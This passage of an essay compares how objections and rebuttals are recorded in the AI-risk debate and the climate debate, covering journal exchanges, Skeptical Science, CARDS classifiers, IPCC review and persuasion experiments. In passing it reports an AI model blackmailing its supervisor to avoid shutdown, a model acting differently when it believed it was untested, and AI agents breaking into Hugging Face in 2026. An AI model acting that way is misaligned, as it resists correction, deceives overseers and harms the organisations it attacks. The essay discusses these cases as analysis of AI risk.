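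A more recent exchange is in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, where Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answer the critics of their article on AI survival stories. The article sets out four ways in which humanity might survive AI:

1. Technical barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
2. People ban the research that would make it so.
3. Powerful systems turn out to have goals that are compatible with our survival.
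4. People can reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones.

The last of these is close to "we can always switch it off", though here it is one possibility to estimate rather than a reason to dismiss the risk.

Dung, one of the critics, pointed out that the list leaves out a way to survive, in which there might be many superhuman AIs and the friendly ones hold back the rest. Since the list may have other omissions, Dung argued, the method gives only an upper limit on the risk. Cappelen and colleagues agreed on both points and were happy to add a fifth story, but they doubted that the omissions made much difference.

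We can check that doubt with invented numbers. Suppose each of the four stories has an 80% chance of failing, given that the ones before it have failed. The chance that all four fail is then 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Adding a fifth story with a 10% chance of success lowers this to about 37%. If the fifth story has a 50% chance instead, the figure falls to about 20%. So the omission is minor only if the missing stories are unlikely to succeed.

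Cappelen and colleagues defend their view by comparing it to guessing why a friend might skip your party. If you list the obvious reasons, such as illness or a better party, you will rarely overlook the real one. The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because we know the usual reasons from having been to many parties, but nobody has yet seen what happens to a species after it builds superhuman AI.

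Svarc, another critic, thought that conflicting goals needn't lead to destruction, since countries have them and mostly don't destroy one another. Cappelen and colleagues answered that deterrence keeps the peace between countries and works only when both sides can do serious damage. Svarc also objected that some of their examples of misbehaving AI were several years old. Cappelen and colleagues responded with newer ones, including a model that behaved differently when it thought it wasn't being tested and another that tried to blackmail its supervisor to avoid being shut down. Those examples are now dated too, since AI agents broke into a real company in 2026.

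### What the format keeps, and what it costs

The responses to Dung and Svarc appear under each critic's name and show which points the authors conceded, disputed or left open. These details usually get lost in a forum thread. By contrast, Clara Collier's revised objection is in a comment thread, separate from her review. If a journal had treated Zador and LeCun's essay as a target article, it could have printed Russell's coffee robot example a few pages later, along with their answer.

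The format still leaves the original article uncorrected. Someone who reads only the article on survival stories will find four of them and miss the fifth, which its authors accepted. Banobi and colleagues found the same problem with rebuttals in fisheries science. An encyclopedia entry can fix this if somebody revises it.

The author also usually gets the last word. Searle answered 27 critics in 1980, and the journal later printed his further response, *The Chinese room revisited* (Searle, 1982). A critic who thinks a response misses the point has to publish elsewhere, as Dennett did, but could reply on a forum that same evening.

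The commentaries on Chalmers's singularity article came two years after it. That delay is tolerable when the question is whether a room can understand Chinese, but long when the dispute is over what current AI systems do. The editors' choice of critics also limits what an exchange can record. Judging by the responses, none of the four contributions on survival stories defends the view that machines will have no goals. A follower of Searle would have been a useful fifth critic, since one author of the survival stories article holds that current language models literally have beliefs and desires.

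Cambridge University Press charges readers without a subscription for *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) and for the 1982 response, although a draft of the 1980 article is free online. The newest exchange, the responses on survival stories, is hosted by the University of Cologne's library and free for anyone to read, but an opinion writer would need to know about the journal *Philosophy of AI* to look it up.

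## Climate: numbered rebuttals, classified claims and formal assessments

An opinion writer with doubts about climate change can find replies more easily than one with doubts about AI risk. A Google search for "the climate has changed before" can lead to Skeptical Science, a website where volunteers number common objections and answer each one at several levels of difficulty. Researchers have also trained software to count how often such objections appear. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the science for governments, requires its authors to answer every comment on their drafts.

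### A number for every myth

Numbered rebuttals predate Skeptical Science. Mark Isaak's Index to Creationist Claims, part of the TalkOrigins Archive website, gives each argument against evolution a code that lets people arguing online point to a reply without retyping it. CF001, for example, is the claim that evolution breaks the second law of thermodynamics. Each entry states the claim, cites a creationist who has made it, and answers it with references. The citation shows that somebody holds the view, which AISafety.info's entry on the off switch doesn't do.

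John Cook founded Skeptical Science in 2007. *Quantifying the impact of Skeptical Science rebuttals in reducing climate misperceptions* (Cook, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) traces the growth of the site's list of rebuttals through studies that used it, from 103 in a 2013 paper to 193 in a 2017 paper and more than 250 now. Readers can browse by number, popularity or topic, and choose a basic, intermediate or advanced answer. In late 2022 the team began revising old rebuttals and adding short "at a glance" introductions to some. The most popular rebuttals each get more than 20,000 views a month. The whole AISafety.info site had fewer visitors than that in the month around its launch, though visitors and views aren't quite the same measure.

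Skeptical Science's *Global Warming & Climate Change Myths* lists "Climate's changed before" first. This is true, since ice ages came and went long before anyone burned coal. But inferring that people can't be causing the present change is a mistake, like arguing that campers can't start forest fires because lightning always has. The site's one-line answer, reproduced in RenewEconomy's *99 climate one liners rebutting denier talking points*, is that the climate reacts to whatever forces it to change at the time, and "humans are now the dominant forcing". A forcing is anything that changes the balance between the energy the Earth absorbs and the energy it gives off, such as a brighter sun or more carbon dioxide.

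A similar objection in the AI debate is that people have wrongly predicted human-level AI before. This is also true, and it doesn't show that the present forecasts are wrong. But it is a better argument than its climate counterpart, because a poor record is a fair reason to trust forecasters less.

### What the software counted

A list of rebuttals doesn't show how often people make each claim. Coan, Boussalis and colleagues (2021), in *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change*, set out to count them. Their project, CARDS (Computer Assisted Recognition of Denial and Skepticism), started from Skeptical Science's list and sorted the claims under five headings:

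1. Global warming isn't happening.
2. People aren't causing it.
3. It isn't bad.
4. Solutions won't work.
5. Climate science and the climate movement are unreliable.

These headings contain 27 narrower claims, which divide into 49 more specific ones. Coan and colleagues collected 255,449 documents published from 1998 to 2020 by 20 conservative think tanks and 33 contrarian blogs, most of them American.

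People had to label examples for the software to learn from. Sixty undergraduates tried first, but they agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance. Coan and colleagues then recruited 30 volunteers from Skeptical Science. In a test, the volunteers put 86% to 97% of the paragraphs that contained a claim under the right heading, but they recognised paragraphs without a claim only half the time. Their experience of rebutting myths may have led them to see claims that weren't there. To reduce the effect of such errors, the researchers had at least three people label each paragraph, used the majority's label, and corrected clear errors in the set they used for the final test.

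On that test the program scored 0.79 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines precision (the share of the program's hits that are correct) with recall (the share of real cases it finds). "The climate has changed before" belongs to claim 2.1, that the warming is a natural cycle. The program found 86% of the paragraphs making that claim, and 82% of its hits were correct. Apart from attacks on solutions and on the science's reliability, this was the most common claim in both the think tanks' documents and the blogs.

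Climate scientists may also write that the climate has changed before, and the 2021 program could not reliably distinguish their use of the statement from a contrarian's, because Coan and colleagues had trained it only on sources they knew to be contrarian. The researchers also chose not to judge whether the claims were true. A few of the claims, such as that carbon capture is unproven, also come from mainstream researchers.

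The main finding is that the mix of claims shifted toward attacks on climate policy. At first, the think tanks attacked policy about as often as they attacked the science and the movement. After 2008, when climate laws became a real prospect in Congress, attacks on policy became more common and remained so. In the second quarter of 2009, as the House prepared to pass a bill to cap emissions, more than 40% of the think tanks' claims were that climate policies do harm. Blogs still attacked scientists and their work most often, but they also wrote more about policy over time. Claims under the first three headings held steady or declined as a share of the total.

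The program did worst on the fourth of the five headings, attacks on solutions. It found only 55% of the paragraphs calling climate policies harmful, and 30% of the paragraphs it put in that group didn't belong there. Together, these errors mean it would count about four such paragraphs for every five that exist. The trend should still hold, unless the program missed many more of them in the early years than in the later ones.

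Later versions address some of these limits. *Augmented CARDS* (2024) first separates contrarian text from mainstream text, then sorts the contrarian text. More than half of the contrarian claims it identified in five million tweets from 2022 attacked people and groups involved in climate work. In *Large language model reveals an increase in climate contrarian speech* (2026), Coan, Malla and colleagues applied a language model to speeches in the US Congress from 1994 to 2023. C3DS, a climate communication research group, has released publicly downloadable models that sort text into more than 100 types of claim.

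Campaigners also use the software, sometimes less cautiously than its makers. CAAD's *COP LOOK LISTEN ISSUE 06* (2025), a newsletter from a coalition against climate disinformation, describes running CARDS on a report that a few contrarian scientists wrote for the US Department of Energy. It counts 132 claims that the science is unreliable and 77 that the impacts won't be bad, and calls them all instances of disinformation. The report may well deserve the criticism, since 85 experts wrote a detailed rebuttal of it. But the software only identifies which claim a paragraph makes. Someone still has to show that the claim is false. A similar program for AI objections would tempt people to skip that step too, with less justification.

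In a post about CARDS, Skeptical Science explains that climate myths from the early 1990s were still circulating in 2021, and that this stability lets a machine learn to recognise them. A program could learn to recognise "AGI is too far away to worry about" just as easily, but each match would need a date because that objection has weakened with time.

### An answer for every comment

The IPCC's authors read the published literature and judge what it supports, but the panel does no research of its own. Outside experts review the first draft, experts and governments review the second, and governments approve the summary line by line. The authors must respond in writing to each comment, and review editors check that the authors have dealt with the substantive ones. The panel later publishes the comments and responses.

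The IPCC's 2021 report on the physical science had 234 authors and received 78,007 comments, or about 333 per author. Anyone who can claim relevant expertise may comment, including sceptics. Vincent Gray, a New Zealand chemist who rejected the mainstream view, sent well over a thousand comments on the 2007 report. An IPCC reviewer can get the text changed before anyone cites it, whereas scientists seldom cite rebuttals published after a paper.

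The rule ensures that a comment gets an answer, but not that the answer is adequate. A draft of the 2007 volume on climate impacts falsely claimed that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035. Japan's government asked how certain this was. The authors said they had made appropriate revisions, but the sentence stayed in, and the panel had to disown it in 2010. Because the comments were public, outsiders could see that a reviewer had questioned the claim and that the authors had done little about it.

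The 2021 report answers "the climate has changed before" by estimating how much each cause contributed to recent warming. The world was about 1.06°C warmer in 2010–2019 than in the late nineteenth century. The report's best estimate is that people caused 1.07°C of warming, with a likely range of 0.8 to 1.3°C. It estimates that the sun and volcanoes contributed between −0.1 and +0.1°C, and the climate's internal variation between −0.2 and +0.2°C. Even if both natural contributions were at the top of their ranges, they would explain 0.3°C, less than a third of the warming, so someone who still thinks the warming is natural has to say which of these estimates is wrong.

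Nobody can yet do this for the claim that a superintelligent system would resist being switched off. Researchers can measure how often current models interfere with shutdown in tests, but they have no record of superintelligent systems to compare with.

### Do readers of rebuttals change their minds?

Skeptical Science had been publishing rebuttals for more than a decade before anyone tested whether they worked. Between November 2021 and July 2025, Cook and colleagues invited 858,016 visitors who had arrived from Google to join a study. Each participant rated one statement, either a fact or a myth, on a six-point scale before reading a rebuttal and again at the end. On the page "Climate's changed before", the myth was that the climate is always changing and present changes are "just natural fluctuation". Only 13,432 people gave the first rating, and 6,261 gave both. Half of those who finished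 spent a minute or less on the page.

Agreement with the myths fell, as intended, but agreement with the facts fell too, and overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Nearly half of the participants had started with the most accurate answer possible, so they could not improve. Among those who started on the wrong side of the scale, 7.2%, or about 150 people, moved to the right side.

The least accurate visitors improved most, and Cook and colleagues conclude from this that the site changes the minds of people who dismiss climate change. That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Someone who starts at the bottom of a scale can only move up, so careless answering alone would produce some of this pattern. The study had no comparison group that read an unrelated page, which would have shown how much of the improvement to attribute to the site. The study is still admirably frank, given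 that the researchers run the site, and nobody has done as much for AISafety.info.

They also compared the three best rebuttals with the three worst. The best ones gave readers a clear fact to replace the myth. Two of the worst were versions of the rebuttal to "CO2 was higher in the past", and neither explained that the sun was cooler then. AISafety.info's comparison with a parent does offer a replacement, because it gives readers a reason why a machine without fear might avoid being switched off.

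### Refuting the fact or exposing the technique

Suppose someone argues that a vaccine must be 100% safe before anyone should take it. A critic could reply with the vaccine's safety record, or could point out that no medicine can meet this standard and that demanding the impossible is a common way to reject good evidence. Researchers call the first reply fact-based and the second technique-based.

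Six online experiments with 1,773 people, five about vaccination and one about climate change, compared fact-based replies with technique-based ones. Participants heard or read somebody arguing against the science, and then got one kind of reply, both or neither. The damage to people's attitudes was greatest when the argument went unanswered. Fact-based replies reduced it by about 0.2 standard deviations and technique-based replies by about 0.3, and giving both showed no clear advantage over giving one.

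Order may also matter. In *A technocognitive approach to detecting fallacies in climate misinformation*, Zanartu, Cook and colleagues (2024) cite research in which explaining the misleading technique worked whether people saw the explanation before or after the misinformation, while facts alone failed if the misinformation came afterwards. They recommend using both facts and explanations of the technique. In Skeptical Science's own field test, though, the only one of the six rebuttals that explicitly explained its myth's fallacy performed second worst. Six rebuttals are too few to settle anything, but the result is a reason not to assume that naming a fallacy will make up for a muddled explanation.

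Zanartu and colleagues also trained a program to detect 12 fallacies in climate misinformation. It identified the right fallacy 74% of the time, compared with 32% for GPT-4, a language model that is now long out of date. The program was good at detecting appeals to fake experts but much worse at detecting when a writer had ignored relevant evidence, because that requires knowledge of the evidence.

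Technique-based replies appeal to people who compile objections to AI risk, and the 2023 survey that sorts objections by type of mistake is a list of such replies. But the experiments only tested replies to claims already known to be false. They can't show whether exposing a supposed technique would also persuade people to reject a sound argument, and Skeptical Science's readers did become less sure of the facts. Both sides of the AI debate accuse each other of anthropomorphism, and some of these accusations must be wrong.

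### How long the effect lasts

Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, tested a text that warns readers about a misleading claim and refutes it before they see it. The claim came from a petition suggesting that scientists disagree about human-caused warming. People who saw only the petition lowered their estimate of scientific agreement from 84% to 80%. Those who had just read the warning raised theirs from 85% to 92%. The benefit shrank over the following month, and memory of the text best predicted how much of the benefit remained. People who reread the text partway through remembered it better, but at the end they weren't significantly more resistant than those who had read it once.

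A conversation can address a person's own reasons, which a printed text can't. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. One group then discussed the theory for three rounds, about eight minutes, with GPT-4 Turbo, which was instructed to "very effectively persuade" them that it was false. A comparison group talked to the model about something else. In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the comparison group, on a scale from 0 to 100, and 27% of the believers ended up below the midpoint. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. The effect was smaller, about 6 points, among people who called the theory extremely important to them.

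Similar conversations about climate change have had less durable results. Remshard, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI*, summarise two such studies, by Czarnek and colleagues and by Hornsey and colleagues:

| Intervention | Immediate effect | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Warning text about the petition (Maertens and colleagues) | 0.74 standard deviations | 0.38 after 8 days, 0.28 after 29 |
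| Conversation about a conspiracy theory (Costello and colleagues, first experiment) | 1.15 standard deviations | No detectable loss after two months |
| Conversation about specific doubts on climate (Czarnek and colleagues) | Doubts fell | About 36% of the effect after a month |
| Conversation about climate scepticism (Hornsey and colleagues) | Scepticism fell | Nothing after two weeks |

The difference may exist because people keep hearing arguments about the climate, while few hear new ones about who shot President Kennedy. If so, objections to AI risk arguments should behave more like the climate objections, since AI is in the news every day.

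The kind of belief may matter too. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, a follow-up, belief in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points, but other poorly supported beliefs fell by only 5. The effect was the same whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert. Reading an article had even less effect. In *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*, climate sceptics who read one newspaper article rated the problem as more urgent by 0.23 standard deviations, but moved by only 0.07 on an index that also included support for policies, personal action and donations. Consistent with these results, an American meta-analysis cited in *Counteracting climate denial*, a review of 65 articles, found that the attitude researchers try to change matters more than the method they use.

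Remshard and colleagues studied 1,201 people who already worried about the climate but misjudged which actions cut emissions most. Some talked to a chatbot that had emissions data and asked about their circumstances, some talked to an ordinary chatbot, some searched the web, and the rest did nothing. The specialised chatbot's users ranked the actions about 0.2 standard deviations more accurately than people who did nothing, but not significantly better than people who searched. The averages hardly support the paper's conclusion that web searches also taught people something, because the searchers' average error of 4.18 places was closer to the 4.26 of those who did nothing than to the 4.01 of the specialised chatbot's users. Better knowledge didn't explain why the specialised chatbot's users were keener to act.

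These experiments are encouraging for anyone who wants to correct a false belief, but they are less useful for deciding which AI objections are false. Costello and colleagues chose beliefs that had little evidence behind them and told the model which side to take. Someone could tell a model to argue the opposite side about the off switch and perhaps move people just as far, so a large effect would show that the reply is persuasive but not that it is right.

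### Are AI sceptics "deniers"?

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) takes its terms from the climate debate. It defines AI risk denial as "denial, dismissal, or unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk". Yampolskiy gives two main reasons for the comparison. First, climate denial delayed action that governments should have taken, and he thinks AI could leave even less time to recover. He compares a sudden leap to superintelligence to the world warming by 100 degrees in a week. Second, tobacco and oil companies denied the harm their products did, and AI researchers and companies also have careers and fortunes at stake. He adds that many commentators seem never to have read the literature, which is consistent with what Gates and Field later found.

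The claim of consensus is the weakest part of the case. Yampolskiy's evidence is a set of open letters and industry coalitions in favour of making AI safe and beneficial, a goal many sceptics could support. His own taxonomy of objections includes "Majority of AI Researchers is not Worried". He answers that expertise in building AI isn't expertise in its safety, just as someone who knows all about cement may know nothing about where to put emergency exits. That is reasonable, but it limits the consensus to AI safety researchers, many of whom joined the field because they were worried. Many climate scientists, by contrast, entered their field because they wanted to study clouds or ice.

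One of his examples also counts against him. In 2009 a panel convened by the main American society for AI research reviewed the fear that people might lose control of intelligent machines, and was sceptical overall. The official expert panel was therefore on the AI sceptics' side, whereas climate deniers reject the official climate panel.

Yampolskiy concedes the most important difference, which is that the evidence about future superintelligence is weaker and nobody can test a system that doesn't exist. He therefore thinks doubt about it is reasonably called scepticism, though he calls denying the risks of existing systems "pure denialism". He also describes the sceptics as very smart and ethical people. Much of the paper's argument for the word "denialism" therefore doesn't apply to the objections in most of its taxonomy.

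The climate debate also offers better evidence of organised effort. Coan and colleagues compared the claims of 14 think tanks with their funding from ten major conservative donors. The think tanks that relied most on these donors devoted a larger share of their claims to attacking the science and scientists, and a smaller share to attacking policy. This is only a correlation across 14 organisations, but it fits a long record of companies and foundations paying to spread doubt. AI companies have a strong interest in avoiding regulation and surely spend some money resisting it. But executives at the same companies have issued some of the best-known warnings, and critics accuse them of doing so to attract investment, so a person's likely motive is a poor guide to which side they are on.

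The five CARDS headings fit objections about AI only in part. "It isn't happening" resembles the claim that AGI is far away, "it isn't bad" resembles the claim that a superintelligence would be kind, and people attack both AI regulation and those who call for it. "People aren't causing it" has no counterpart, since nobody doubts that people build AI. The switch-off and tool objections don't fit well under any heading. They are claims about how a machine would behave or how engineers could design it, and people as well informed as LeCun and Drexler have made serious versions of them.

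"Denier" is a fair word for someone who rejects a well-documented event because it is inconvenient. There are more such events in 2026 than when Yampolskiy wrote, and someone who insists that AI agents never broke into Hugging Face would be a denier. Someone who accepts that it happened but thinks better engineering will prevent worse incidents is making a forecast. Calling that person a denier implies that the objection has already been answered, which discourages people from checking whether it has improved.

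### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is the nearest thing AI has to an IPCC assessment. It grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England and is chaired by Yoshua Bengio. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. About 100 experts worked on each, including an advisory panel with members nominated by some 30 countries and by international bodies. Like the IPCC, the report reviews existing research and leaves policy decisions to governments.

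It handles disagreement mainly by describing the range of opinion. The 2025 edition reported that some experts thought it implausible that people would lose control of AI within several years, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. This is a fair picture of a divided field, and a more honest one than an average would be. It also includes sceptics' views in an official document, even though Bengio himself is worried about the risks.

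But a reader can't learn from such a sentence who holds which view, or how a sceptic responds to the standard reply. The IPCC's published comments preserve such exchanges, but the AI report doesn't appear to have a comparable public archive. Governments also don't approve the report's summary line by line, so the writers keep control of the text. This protects it from diplomatic bargaining but means that no government has formally accepted its wording.

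The IPCC assesses how good the evidence is separately from how far experts agree, which would be useful for claims about AI too. Experts can be divided on two claims for different reasons. Tests have examined whether today's models sometimes act to avoid shutdown, and people disagree about what the results mean, but whether a superintelligence would do so is mostly a matter of argument. A reader who sees only that experts disagree might think another year of tests would settle both questions.

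The AI report comes out much more often than the IPCC's assessments of the physical science, the last two of which were eight years apart, but it still falls behind events. The February 2026 edition found that current systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control but were improving in relevant ways. The attack on Hugging Face came five months later. The finding may still stand, because people did regain control, but anyone citing it now should also mention the attack. Bengio's team published two shorter updates between the first and second editions, and a similar update would suit a change like this one.

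Answering every comment in public would slow the report down. If each of its 100 or so experts received as many comments as each IPCC author did, they would have about 33,000 to answer, which would take nearly 2,800 hours at five minutes per comment. They could start with the pages on loss of control, where sceptics' comments and the authors' replies would be most worth keeping.
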